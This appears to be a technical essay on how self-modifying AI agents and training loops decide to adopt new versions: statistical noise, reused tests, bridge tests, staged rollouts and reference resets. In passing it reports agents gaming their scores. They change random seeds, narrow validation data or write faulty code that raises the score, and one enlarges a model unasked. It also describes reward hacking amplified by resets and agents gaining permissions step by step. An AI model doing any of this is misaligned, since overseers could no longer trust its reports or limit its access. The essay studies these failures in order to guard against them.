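Choosing the candidate with the highest score favours candidates that scored well by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If all the candidates are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of σ, the best score will on average be about 1.03σ too high with 4 candidates and about 1.77σ too high with 16. At a σ of 4 points, the best of 16 would appear to be about 7 points better than it is.

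The candidates usually do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true quality has a standard deviation of *s*, and both quality and noise follow normal distributions, then on average

real lead = measured lead × *s*² / (*s*² + σ²),

where the lead is the distance from the average candidate. If *s* is 2 points and σ is 4, the fraction is 4/20. A winner that scores 8 points above the average candidate is then only 1.6 points better.

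In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying text and solving maths problems. The models proposed four rewrites per round, and Hu and Tang also tested each one on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would replace. When the winner was chosen using 16 questions, its real lead was 1% to 51% of its measured lead.

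The same effect appears when researchers choose which finished version to report. In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) improved a harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one set of tasks and tested several versions on a second set. The version that scored best on the second set beat the original harness by 7.3 points. The version they had selected on the first set beat it by only 3.1 points, and this smaller gain is the better estimate of how well the method carries over to new tasks.

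Their adoption test also shows that a few repeats may not be enough. They ran each candidate four times on each of 100 tasks and adopted it if it succeeded more often than the current version. One candidate succeeded in 239 of the 400 runs, against 230 for its predecessor. When they later repeated the test with the same code, it succeeded in 256. That difference of 17 runs is almost twice the 9-run lead that had justified adoption.

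### How can a series of apparent gains make a system worse?

An agent that adopts every higher-scoring version can still get worse. Suppose each proposal is actually 1 point worse than the version it would replace, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 4 points. Each proposal then has a 40% chance of scoring higher. After 50 proposals, the agent will have adopted about 20 and lost about 20 points, although each adopted version scored about 2.9 points higher than the last on average. This is bio-creep caused by noise rather than a generous margin. Hu and Tang prove the general result for agents that use new test questions in each round.

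*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) looked for this effect in small Qwen models that edited their own instructions. The models kept any edit that raised their score on 40 questions, and an audit with 120 other questions checked whether the edit had helped. When no large improvement was available, the models adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these edits showed no benefit in the audit. The worst-affected model lost 4.9 points.

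ZayxShawn's remedy resembles a series of bets. Both versions answer the same questions. The test starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the candidate is right and by 0.5 when only the incumbent is right, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The agent adopts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better, the stake can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Like a confidence sequence, the test allows the agent to check the result after every question.

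In another experiment, ZayxShawn gave the models one harmful instruction, so that removing it would be a large improvement. The betting rule adopted only that change. The simple rule, which keeps every higher score, adopted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these didn't help. But removing the harmful instruction was worth 57 points or more. When ZayxShawn reduced the available improvement to 18 points, the betting rule gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18.

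None of three stricter rules beat the simple rule overall in Hu and Tang's main study, which they planned in advance and ran on four combinations of model and task. The stricter rules were a significance test, a threshold based on earlier runs, and a second comparison on separate questions. On one classification task, using the significance test reduced the improvement by 7 points with one model and 12 with another. A real gain seldom reaches significance with so few questions, so a strict rule rejects many good candidates. A strict rule makes more sense when most proposals are useless or harmful.

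An apparent improvement is more likely to be luck late in a run, because successful changes get smaller while measurement noise doesn't shrink in the same way. *Rehearse* (2026) reports logs from an automated research system in which 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds, compared with 43% from the sixth round onwards. The average size of a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

### What happens when a team reuses its test questions?

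If every round uses the same questions, the current version keeps any points it gained by luck. A candidate without the same luck has to be better by at least that much to win. Hu and Tang suggest that this may make the simple rule more cautious and protect the system from decline, but that it may also lead the rule to reject real improvements.

However, the score on reused questions becomes misleading. By the end of Hu and Tang's main runs, the score on 16 reused questions was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 reused questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, the reported score with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

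A separate check can correct much of the exaggeration in measured gains. Hu and Tang tested the first and current versions on 64 questions that had played no part in selection. This took 128 answers, a tenth of the number the loop had used with 16 questions. The check removed the exaggeration on average, but individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points. Measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

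Held-out questions no longer provide an independent test once they have been used to select candidates. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that adopted a repair only if accuracy on a held-out set did not fall. This check exposed much false progress, such as an 18-point gain that shrank to 4 points on the held-out set. But a repair could pass without improving accuracy, and in one of five experiments the loop adopted changes that were within the noise and ended with a gain of only 1 point. The other four ended with gains of 5 to 10 points. These gains were measured on the same held-out questions used to select the repairs, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

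Repeated feedback can raise a score without any knowledge of the subject. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, reverses every sheet that scores below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote across the sheets. The final answers will score about 79% on this test and 50% on any other, because the scores revealed some of this test's answers.

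Machine learning competitions face this problem when they publish a score for every entry. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose giving less feedback. Their algorithm shows a new score only if an entry beats the competitor's previous best by a set step, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of 1 point and a previous best of 80%, the algorithm shows 80% both for an entry that scores 80.5% and for one that scores 60%.

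This works because the displayed score can rise only about 100 times if the step is 1 point, however many entries a competitor submits. There are therefore few ways for the feedback to influence later entries. Blum and Hardt prove that with *k* entries and *n* test questions, a suitable step keeps the error in the displayed best score to the order of

(ln(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

With ordinary scores, the error can grow with √*k*. Lonkar notes that the reusable holdout, a method by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, also relies on limiting the information each test releases.

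The Ladder's guarantee covers the worst case. With a step of 5 points and 1,000 entries, the published bound requires about 50,000 questions to keep the displayed score within 10 points of the truth with 95% probability. In practice, the method may need far fewer. It also hides real improvements smaller than the step, so it would miss most of the late gains in the logs from *Rehearse*.

### Why could AlphaZero do without a gate?

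AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. A new version replaced the current best player only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the best player then generated the games for further training. New versions were always tested against the current best player, so the reference changed with each replacement.

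If two equally good players play 400 games, the share that one of them wins has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. A result of 55% is two standard errors above the expected 50%, so a candidate that is only as good as its opponent passes about 2% of the time.

| New player's true win rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 48% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 52% | 12% |
| 55% | 50% |
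| 60% | 98% |

Unlike a non-inferiority test, this gate almost always rejects candidates that are slightly worse. That makes a long decline unlikely even with a rolling reference, but the gate also rejects most small improvements.

A match doesn't need a fixed length. In *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019), a similar program ended the match as soon as a 95% confidence interval for the win rate excluded 50%. If the interval narrowed to less than 10 percentage points before that, which takes roughly 400 games between equal players, the program kept the old player. This method needs fewer games when one player is clearly better. But because the program checks the interval repeatedly, the real error rate is not exactly 5%, as the researchers acknowledge.

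With AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, DeepMind stopped evaluating updated networks first and used each one immediately, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). In the training runs described in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a newer network took over the self-play games after every 1,000 of the million training steps.

This could work, probably because the rules of the game supply a correct result for every new game. If an update makes the network worse at some kind of position, the resulting losses become training data that pushes later updates back towards good play, so no earlier version has to serve as the standard. An agent that rewrites its instructions and tests them on 40 questions has much weaker protection. If those questions don't reveal the fault in a bad rewrite, it can stay in place indefinitely, and the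 agent will build its next version from it.

### What does Lonkar's adoption rule require?

Lonkar's proposal for self-modifying agents addresses selection, reuse and unreliable evaluators together. As described in the first section, a candidate has to beat the incumbent on at least one main objective and stay within a margin of a fixed reference on every protected capability. The required gain, δ, must be large enough to matter in practice, and the margin is ε. The rule also sets three conditions:

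- The team freezes the candidate before drawing any test tasks.
- The candidate and the version it is up against do the same new tasks. If the team uses the results to revise the candidate, the revision needs another set.
- The candidate must meet requirements that no score can outweigh, such as limits on the tools it may use.

A candidate that passes first handles a small share of real work, and the team restores the incumbent if problems appear.

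The evaluator needs checking too, because an update can change an agent's writing style as well as its performance. A language model used as a judge may give higher scores to answers in the new style even when they are no better. Lonkar therefore requires a separate calibration sample for each candidate, in which a trusted procedure, such as a panel of experts, also scores both versions. The difference between the two evaluations shows how much the usual evaluator overrates the candidate.

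With all scores between 0 and 1, the rule calculates a cautious estimate of the real improvement:

*L* = *d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*) − *w* − √(8 ln(1/*c*) / *m*).

Here *d* is the average improvement according to the usual evaluator on *n* tasks, and *w* is the average flattery on *m* calibration tasks. The two square roots, which Lonkar calls radii, allow for chance in each sample. The accepted probabilities that these allowances are too small are *e* and *c*, respectively. The candidate passes on a main objective if *L* is at least δ, and on a protected capability if *L* is at least −ε.

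Suppose the candidate scores 0.18 higher, the evaluator overrates it by 0.03, and both radii are 0.05. Then *L* = 0.18 − 0.05 − 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.05. A raw gain of 0.18 is therefore only just enough to pass if the required gain is 0.05.

Like two of the policies in the previous section, the rule has an error budget, α, which it divides among all candidates. For candidate number *j* and a total of *R* measures, it sets

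*e* = *c* = 3α / (π² *j*² *R*).

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so all the values of *e* and *c* add up to exactly α over an endless series of candidates. If the rule's assumptions hold, the chance that it ever accepts a candidate that fails the requirements on improvement or protected capabilities is at most α. The error budget never runs out, but each new candidate gets a smaller share and needs more data. Replacing the reference uses part of the same budget.

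### How much data does the rule need?

The table shows the sample sizes for α = 0.05, two measures and a radius of 0.05 for each sample.

| Candidate | Evaluation tasks per measure | Calibration tasks per measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3,900 | 15,600 |
| 10th | 7,600 | 30,400 |
| 100th | 11,300 | 45,100 |

Calibration takes four times as many tasks because it compares two differences. Each measured improvement can range from −1 to 1, so the gap between two of them can range from −2 to 2. Doubling the range doubles the radius, and bringing the radius back to its original size takes four times as many tasks.

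These samples are large enough for a valid estimate but too small to make a good candidate likely to pass. With both radii at 0.05, Lonkar's analysis guarantees a high chance of acceptance only if the real gain exceeds the required minimum by 20 points. With three measures and a real gain 10 points above the minimum, the first candidate would need about 84,600 tasks per measure for the same guarantee. Few teams could pay experts to judge that many answers for each update.

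The formula requires so many tasks partly because it assumes the largest possible variation in scores. If two versions gave different results on only 10% of pass-or-fail tasks, a normal approximation would require about 240 evaluation tasks for the first candidate instead of 3,900. That approximation doesn't give the same guarantee, but Lonkar mentions other bounds that use the observed variation and still give a guarantee under suitable assumptions.

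Lonkar tested the rule only in a simulation, with no real agent. Each simulated campaign had ten candidates. On average, half improved the main measure by 25 points and half lowered it by 10, and the required gain was 5 points. When the evaluator scored every candidate 25 points too high, the rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns without calibration and in none with it. This result follows from the chosen numbers, because a 10-point loss scored 25 points too high appears as a 15-point gain. When the scores were too high by 10 points or less, neither version of the rule accepted a harmful candidate.

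Calibration also caused the rule to reject beneficial candidates when data were limited. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, the calibrated rule accepted between 53% and 76% of the beneficial candidates, while the uncalibrated rule accepted all of them. With 20,000 tasks, both rules accepted all of them.

The calibration tasks must represent the tasks in the main test. In another simulation, the evaluator overrated candidates by 25 points in the main test but by only 5 in the calibration sample. The rule accepted harmful candidates in every campaign, even with 100,000 tasks in each sample, because a larger sample doesn't make the calibration tasks more representative.

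### When a higher score comes from a bug

Larger samples also don't help if the score rises for the wrong reason. In automated research systems, an agent often works in a loop, changing code, running an experiment and keeping the change only if the score improves. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) warns that such loops can raise the score by changing the random seed or narrowing the validation data, without improving the system. The paper's own system keeps a permanent record of each experiment's predicted and actual results.

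Wu and Hsieh (2026), in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, used a keep-or-revert loop to improve search rankings for a large travel platform. The agent sometimes wrote incorrect code that raised the score, for instance by making the model larger without being asked. A loop that used only the score could have kept these versions as improvements. Wu and Hsieh therefore have the agent write notes on each version's code so people can check what it changed.

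The paper's reported gains also come from single runs. On the paper's scale, a human-designed model improved rankings by 0.118, and the loop added another 0.083. One step contributed only 0.002, which the paper acknowledges is within the noise between runs.

A low score can also mislead, and reverting after one bad result can discard a useful change. A redesign of the model's input at first scored 0.068, well below the human-designed version. The agent then found that the learning rate was too high for the new design. With a lower rate, the redesign reached 0.159 and became the basis for all the later gains.

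The video platform Kuaishou uses stricter conditions for changes to its recommendation system. According to *AgentX* (2026), a change tested on real users must have a statistically significant effect of at least a minimum size and must not do unacceptable damage elsewhere. For offline experiments on the model, an agent must also state in advance how the change should work and which measurements would confirm it.

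In one experiment, a new component raised the model's accuracy score by 0.0003, but measurements showed that the component had stayed almost inactive throughout training. The system did not record the gain. The agent traced the fault to the component's starting values and corrected it with one line of code. The gain was then 0.0022, and the measurements confirmed that the component was working.

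## When may the reference state itself be replaced?

A candidate can go into service once there is good evidence that it beats the incumbent. Making it the reference state is a bigger step, because the team will judge every later version against it, and any fault it has becomes part of the standard. The team must eventually take this step, since a fixed reference becomes too easy to beat or stops running. Lonkar's work on self-modifying agents and research on staged releases together suggest seven conditions for replacing a reference.

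| Condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A direct comparison with the old reference (a bridge test) | The standard drops, and later comparisons don't show it |
| A limit on the total loss, set in advance | Many replacements each lose a little |
| Requirements that no score can offset | A high average hides a serious violation, such as the use of a forbidden tool |
| An approver separate from the proposer | An agent approves its own changes |
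| A record of the version's origin and tests | Nobody can check or repeat the comparison later |
| A trial on a limited amount of real work | A fault appears only after full release |
| A tested way back | The team finds a fault but can't restore the old version |

### How does a bridge test work?

A bridge test runs the proposed reference and the old one on the same new tasks and scores them in the same way. In Lonkar's scheme, the team first sets ρ, the largest loss it will accept. It then makes a cautious estimate of the new reference's gain over the old one, as it does for any other candidate, allowing for chance and for evaluator bias toward the new version. The team can replace the old reference only if this estimate is at least −ρ.

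Suppose the tolerance is 1 point, the measured loss is 0.5 points and the allowance for uncertainty is 2 points. The cautious estimate is −2.5 points, so the new version doesn't pass, even though its measured loss is within the tolerance. Lonkar would call this result inconclusive rather than a rejection. The old reference stays in either case, but an inconclusive result may mean only that the test was too small.

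Small tolerances require very large tests. In Lonkar's analysis, the number of tasks needed grows as 1/*g*², where *g* is the distance between the new version's true result and the lowest acceptable one. As the previous section noted, a distance of 10 points requires about 84,600 tasks per measure for the first test. If the new version is exactly as good as the old one and the tolerance is 1 point, the distance is also 1 point, and the test requires about 8.5 million tasks per measure, a hundred times as many.

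A normal approximation requires far fewer tasks. If two equally good versions give different results on 10% of pass-or-fail tasks, the new version needs about 6,200 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing a single test with a 5% error rate, which is still a lot for most teams. It's therefore easier to replace a reference rarely, with a clearly better version, than often, with versions that are about as good.

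### How much can a series of replacements lose?

Let *Q*(*A*) be the average score of version *A* on one protected capability. Suppose a team has replaced its first reference, *A*₀, with *A*₁ and later with *A*₂, and that the version now in use, *A*, is within a margin ε of *A*₂. The tests have established three inequalities:

*Q*(*A*₁) − *Q*(*A*₀) ≥ −ρ₁

*Q*(*A*₂) − *Q*(*A*₁) ≥ −ρ₂

*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*₂) ≥ −ε

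On the left, *Q*(*A*₁) and *Q*(*A*₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Adding the three lines cancels them and leaves

*Q*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*₀) ≥ −(ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂).

Each further replacement adds one line and one tolerance. The result is Lonkar's cumulative bound, under which the current version can be worse than the first reference by at most ε plus the sum of all the bridge tolerances. With a margin ε of 0.02 and a tolerance of 0.01 for each of five replacements, the permitted loss is 0.02 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.07, or 7 points out of 100.

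As with any fixed reference, the number of versions adopted between replacements doesn't affect the result.

Because the tests use samples, some of the inequalities might be false. Lonkar guarantees that they all hold with probability at least 1 − α, provided ordinary tests and bridge tests share one error budget. Each test gets the next number in a single sequence, and a rejection or rollback doesn't restart the count. Otherwise a team could repeat a bridge test until the new version passed by luck.

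The bound grows with each replacement, and after fifty it would permit a loss of 0.52. A team therefore also needs a limit on the total loss. If that limit is 0.07, the five replacements above use it up, and a sixth must show no loss. Alternatively, the team can test the sixth directly against *A*₀, if *A*₀ still runs. If the new reference is within 0.01 of *A*₀, any version within 0.02 of that reference is within 0.03 of *A*₀, regardless of the earlier replacements.

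Lonkar's bound does not count improvements, but the team can include them by adding the cautious estimates from the bridge tests instead of the tolerances. If the tests showed that one of the five replacements gained at least 0.03, the largest possible loss would be 0.02 + 4 × 0.01 − 0.03 = 0.03. The team would still have to decide whether to let later versions lose that gain.

### What if the test changes?

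The intermediate scores cancel only if they measure the same thing in both comparisons. Suppose a pipeline edits short and long documents. Short documents make up 90% of the old test and half of the new one.

| Reference | Short documents | Long documents | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Second | 91 | 71 | 89 | 81 |
| Third | 90 | 70 | 88 | 80 |

The team compares the first two references on the old test and finds a loss of 1 point. It then switches tests, compares the second reference with the third, and again finds a loss of 1 point. The two losses add up to 2 points, but on the new test the third reference is 10 points worse than the first. The old test contained so few long documents that a 19-point loss on them barely lowered the overall score.

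Running the first reference on the new test would reveal the problem. If the team kept separate results for short and long documents, it could also recalculate the old scores using the new proportions, although the figure for long documents would come from only a tenth of the old tasks. If only the marking has changed, the team can mark the saved outputs again.

Re-scoring can't measure losses on work that the new test leaves out. If the new test contains no tables, for example, a version that damages tables will look fine, so the team should keep using the old test for any work that still matters. Re-scoring also can't undo the harm from versions that were already in use.

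A search system at ByteDance shows how the total gain across successive versions can become hard to measure. *A Case-Driven Multi-Agent Framework for E-Commerce Search Relevance* (2026) describes how the system retrains the model that judges whether products match a search. This happens daily, and automatic safeguards can stop a bad version before it is promoted. ByteDance reports gains of 2.71%, 3.1% and 4.36% in side-by-side comparisons over three phases, each against the version deployed just before. Adding these figures doesn't give the gain over the first version, because each was measured against a different version. The company's standards for relevance also change over time. To measure the total gain, ByteDance would have to compare the first and latest versions on the same searches under the same standards.

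### Requirements that a high score can't offset

An average score can almost completely hide a rare disaster. If a new version completes 2% more tasks but deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 tasks, counting each deletion as a failed task lowers its score by only 0.01 percentage points. Lonkar's rule guards against this by including requirements that no score can outweigh. These requirements can also limit access to data and the use of resources.

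Where possible, these checks should give a definite answer, as a check against a list of permitted tools does. Lonkar accepts that a trained classifier can help to sort cases, but not that it can be the only safeguard against something unacceptable. The list also needs a fixed reference. If each version can add one permission to the previous version's list, an agent can end up with far more access than anyone would have approved in a single step.

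Lonkar also separates proposing a change, measuring it and deciding which risks are acceptable. If one agent does all three using the same evidence, it can keep confirming its own mistakes. A person doesn't have to approve every small update, but human review makes sense when a change could do serious harm or the evaluator is unreliable. It also seems to make sense when changing the reference, because a mistake there affects every later decision.

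The record should identify the exact candidate and the version it was compared with, the test tasks, the evaluator and its scoring rules, and the results of any trial. Without these details, nobody can re-score an old reference or find out why it was approved.

### The Two-Gate rule

Cumulative loss isn't a danger if every new reference is a proven improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that change their own harness while the language model stays the same. Such an agent usually looks at tasks it failed and tries to fix the cause, but the fix may break tasks that used to succeed.

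Let *Z* be the share of tasks that the current agent fails. The change in its overall average score is

*Z* × (average change on failed tasks) + (1 − *Z*) × (average change on successful tasks).

An agent may fail a task on one run and succeed on the next, so a task can count partly towards both groups. Call the first term *L*. For the successful tasks, Cai and colleagues limit the average size of the change, up or down, to δ. They then assume the worst, which is that all of this change is a loss. The candidate must be better overall if

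*L* > (1 − *Z*)δ.

With a failure rate of 30% and an allowed change of 0.05, *L* must exceed 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Out of 100 tasks, 30 fail and 70 succeed. The candidate might lose up to 3.5 of the 70 successes, so it has to fix more than 3.5 of the 30 failures, which is an average gain of more than about 0.117 per failed task.

In practice, the team has to estimate all these quantities. The Two-Gate rule sets a minimum, τ, for the measured value of *L* and a maximum, δ, for the measured change on successful tasks. It also calculates a guaranteed gain,

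Δ = τ − ε(*L*) − (1 − *Z* + ε(*Z*)) × (δ + ε(*D*)),

where *Z* is now the measured failure rate and the three ε terms are the possible errors in *L*, *Z* and the change on successful tasks. A candidate can pass only if Δ is positive. With possible errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03 in the example above, τ has to exceed about 0.077 instead of 0.035. The candidate would then need to fix about a quarter of the failed tasks.

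The rule protects only the overall average. If the 3.5 lost successes were all the tasks in Portuguese, the agent could lose its ability to work in Portuguese and still pass. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter limit that protects every group of tasks above a chosen size, but checking it takes more data.

They also ran an experiment with programming tasks from DS-1000, a data-science benchmark. An agent made 288 attempts to improve its harness, and only two passed validation. When they tested the candidates repeatedly on other tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had produced them. One rejected candidate had a measured *L* of 0.146, above the required 0.05, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 0.038. Further runs supported an overall gain of at least 0.056 on the tasks used for the recheck. Validation had used only 48 tasks, too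 few to detect this improvement.

The main target in this experiment was also loose. It required *L* to be at least 0.05 but allowed an average change of 0.50 on successful tasks. By Cai and colleagues' formula, that guarantees an overall gain only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks, so some candidates that met the target may have made the agent worse.

### Why can gains add up when the reference moves?

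Under the Two-Gate rule, the agent is compared with its immediate predecessor, so the reference moves at every adoption. The guaranteed gains still accumulate. If *J*(*A*) is the overall average score of version *A*, each adoption from one version to the next satisfies

*J*(new version) − *J*(old version) ≥ Δ.

As in Lonkar's proof, adding these inequalities cancels all the versions in between, so the last version is better than the first by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. Five adoptions with a guaranteed gain of 0.01 each make the agent at least 0.05 better. Lonkar's scheme permits a loss at each step instead of requiring a gain, so five replacements with a tolerance of 0.01 each could make the reference 0.05 worse.

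Cai and colleagues attach two conditions to this result. The chance of a wrong approval has to stay small over the whole series, so a total risk of 5% over twenty steps would allow 0.25% per step. The team also needs new data after each adoption, because the old labels show which tasks the previous agent failed and the old results helped to select its successor.

The guarantee covers only the overall average, whereas Lonkar's bound covers each protected capability. Suppose each adoption raises the average by 1 point but lowers the score on medical documents, which make up 5% of the work, by 10 points. After five adoptions, the agent's average is 5 points higher, but its score on medical documents is 50 points lower. A team can avoid this by keeping a separate fixed reference for medical documents while using the Two-Gate rule to decide which versions enter service.

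A change in the mix of tasks also weakens the guarantee. For each change, Cai and colleagues subtract the total variation distance, which in a simple case is the share of tasks that moves from one category to another. In the earlier example, short documents fell from 90% of the test to 50%, so the deduction would be 0.40, enough to cancel forty guaranteed gains of 0.01. The real effect could be much smaller, because the deduction covers the worst case.

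### Releasing a new version in stages

Some faults appear only in real use. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose a seven-stage process for upgrading a robot's software modules, such as the one that grasps objects:

1. The system registers the new version with its origin, permissions and dependencies, but doesn't use it yet.
2. Initial checks establish whether other components can still call the new version, whether the safety rules cover it, whether it behaves as expected, and whether the system could recover if it failed.
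3. The new version runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where it has to cope with noise, delays and missing tools.
4. It then runs in shadow mode, receiving the same live inputs as the current version while only the current version controls the robot.
5. The system activates the new version, with restrictions or human approval where the risk is higher.
6. Monitoring continues after activation.
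7. If the new version causes problems, the system restores the previous one and records what happened.

Asking about recovery reveals faults that ordinary safety rules can miss. Qin and colleagues give the example of a new grasping module that succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. Each grasp stays within the force limit, so the safety rules allow it. But the procedure for restoring the old module relied on the alignment check, so the upgrade makes that procedure less reliable.

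In Lonkar's scheme, the team can also restrict the first live trial to certain users or tools. That may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents. An agent that can change records may be safer in shadow mode or with human approval for each action. The candidate must not modify itself during the trial, because the team would then be watching a version it had never tested.

### How well did the staged process work?

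Qin and colleagues tested their process on a simulated robot arm. The initial checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and accepted all 18 good ones. The researchers had built most of the faults to match the properties being checked, so the checks might do worse against unexpected faults.

They also compared three policies over six rounds of upgrades. The table shows averages from the final round of 15 runs.

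| | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The staged process prevented unsafe activations, but it increased task completion by only 1.9 points, about a quarter of the 7.4-point increase from immediate upgrades. These figures don't support Qin and colleagues' claim that the staged process preserved most of the benefit of upgrading. However, the results varied so much between runs that the true difference is uncertain.

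One reason may be that the process rejected many good upgrades. In a test of three sets of safety rules, it stopped every faulty candidate, but an error rate rose from 54% under the loosest rules to 64% under the strictest. Qin and colleagues call this the false acceptance rate, yet they attribute the increase to stricter rules rejecting more good candidates. If it is actually the false rejection rate, the process rejected more than half of the good upgrades.

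Shadow mode found about 40% of the problems detected before activation, including every case of a module retrying unstably, which the sandbox never detected. For an AI pipeline, the equivalent would be to run a new version on copies of real requests without showing users its answers.

After activation, the researchers disturbed the robot's sensors, movements and surroundings to trigger rollbacks. About 80% of the rollbacks succeeded, so a rollback may fail when the team needs it. Qin and colleagues estimate that the success rate would fall to 58% without the initial check on recovery. They calculated this from recorded runs instead of repeating the experiment, but it suggests that teams should test rollbacks before release.

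### What does it take to restore an old reference?

Restoring an earlier prompt may not restore the earlier agent. If the new version has converted its memory file to another format, the old version may be unable to read it. Lonkar recommends saving the old configuration, the tool versions, a copy of the memory and any steps needed to convert the memory back. Lonkar also recommends rehearsing the whole restoration.

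A team that goes back to an old reference also has to retest or withdraw the versions it accepted against the newer one. Suppose a team makes version B its reference in March and accepts versions C and D against it. In May, the team discovers that the bridge test for B was faulty and restores the earlier reference, A. C and D passed only in comparison with B, so their approvals no longer show how they compare with A. The team can use the record to find which approvals depended on B.

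### Moving the anchor in reinforcement learning

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face a similar choice. They reward a model for good answers but penalise it for moving too far from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reference preserves fluent language, the ability to follow instructions and a tendency to give reasonable answers.

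Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(current model, reference policy),

where KL is the divergence described earlier. A larger β makes it more costly to move away from the reference. The best solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference by *e*^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

This penalty can eventually stop progress. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover newer work, reports that training on automatically checkable answers tends to stall after a few hundred steps. By then the model has moved so far from the fixed reference that the penalty outweighs the useful part of the training signal. ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning), a 2025 method, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. It also resets the optimiser, which keeps track of recent updates.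 The penalty still applies, but it is now measured from the new copy.

Resetting the reference removes the limit that a fixed reference places on drift. Suppose the original model answers X 10% of the time and Y 90% of the time. X earns a reward of 1, Y earns 0, and β is 0.5. With a fixed reference, the best solution raises the probability of X to about 45%, and further training can't improve on that. If the developers reset the reference to this trained model and train again, the probability of X rises to 86%. After another reset, it reaches 98%.

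Each full round multiplies the odds of X by *e*^(1/β). After *k* rounds the odds have grown by *e*^(*k*/β), the same as after one round with the penalty reduced to β/*k*. Resetting the reference therefore weakens the constraint to stay near the original model, even though β never changes. Real training may stop well short of the best solution in each round, so the model may move less than this, but the penalty no longer limits its total distance from the original.

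That is useful if X is a correct proof and the reward is reliable. If X is a wrong answer that exploits a fault in the scoring program, each reset makes it more likely, and the result becomes the new baseline. Developers can guard against this by keeping the original model for bridge tests. The training penalty can then use the latest copy as its reference, while the original remains the standard for fluency, following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

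## Can any acceptance test guarantee lasting improvement?

The rules in the previous section rely on samples, so any approval could be wrong. A stricter test would approve a change only after proving that it is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a program.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and another that searches for proofs, and it can rewrite both. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what is known about its environment, and the utility it should maximise, such as its total future reward. The machine changes its code only after proving that the change has higher expected utility than keeping the current code.

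If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so a change also has to beat waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber proves that each change is therefore the best available in this sense, if the axioms are consistent. Every change gives the machine a new reference, but small losses can't accumulate because no change is a loss.

Some proofs may be easy. If a change makes part of the proof search twice as fast and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine can prove that it's worthwhile without calculating the exact benefit. But as Schmidhuber acknowledges, the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. For an agent built on a language model, nobody has the axioms needed to deduce how a reworded prompt changes the model's answers.

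The guarantee also depends on whether the axioms define improvement correctly. If they define a better contract as a shorter one, the machine can prove that deleting the termination clause improves the contract.

### Why is it hard to trust a successor?

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) examined a difficulty for an agent that acts only when it has proved an action safe, and that builds a successor which follows the same rule. The agent can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will meet situations that nobody foresaw. It therefore needs a general principle that any action the successor proves safe is safe.

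If both use the same axioms, this amounts to the principle that whatever those axioms prove is true. The agent can't prove this principle because of Löb's theorem, which states that if a set of axioms proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it also proves *P*. Axioms that proved the principle for every *P* would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

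The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before, which would be a kind of cumulative drift. If the agent instead trusts its successor without a reason, it could put tasks off forever, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes. For example, an agent that has to send a report could decide every day that tomorrow's version will send it.

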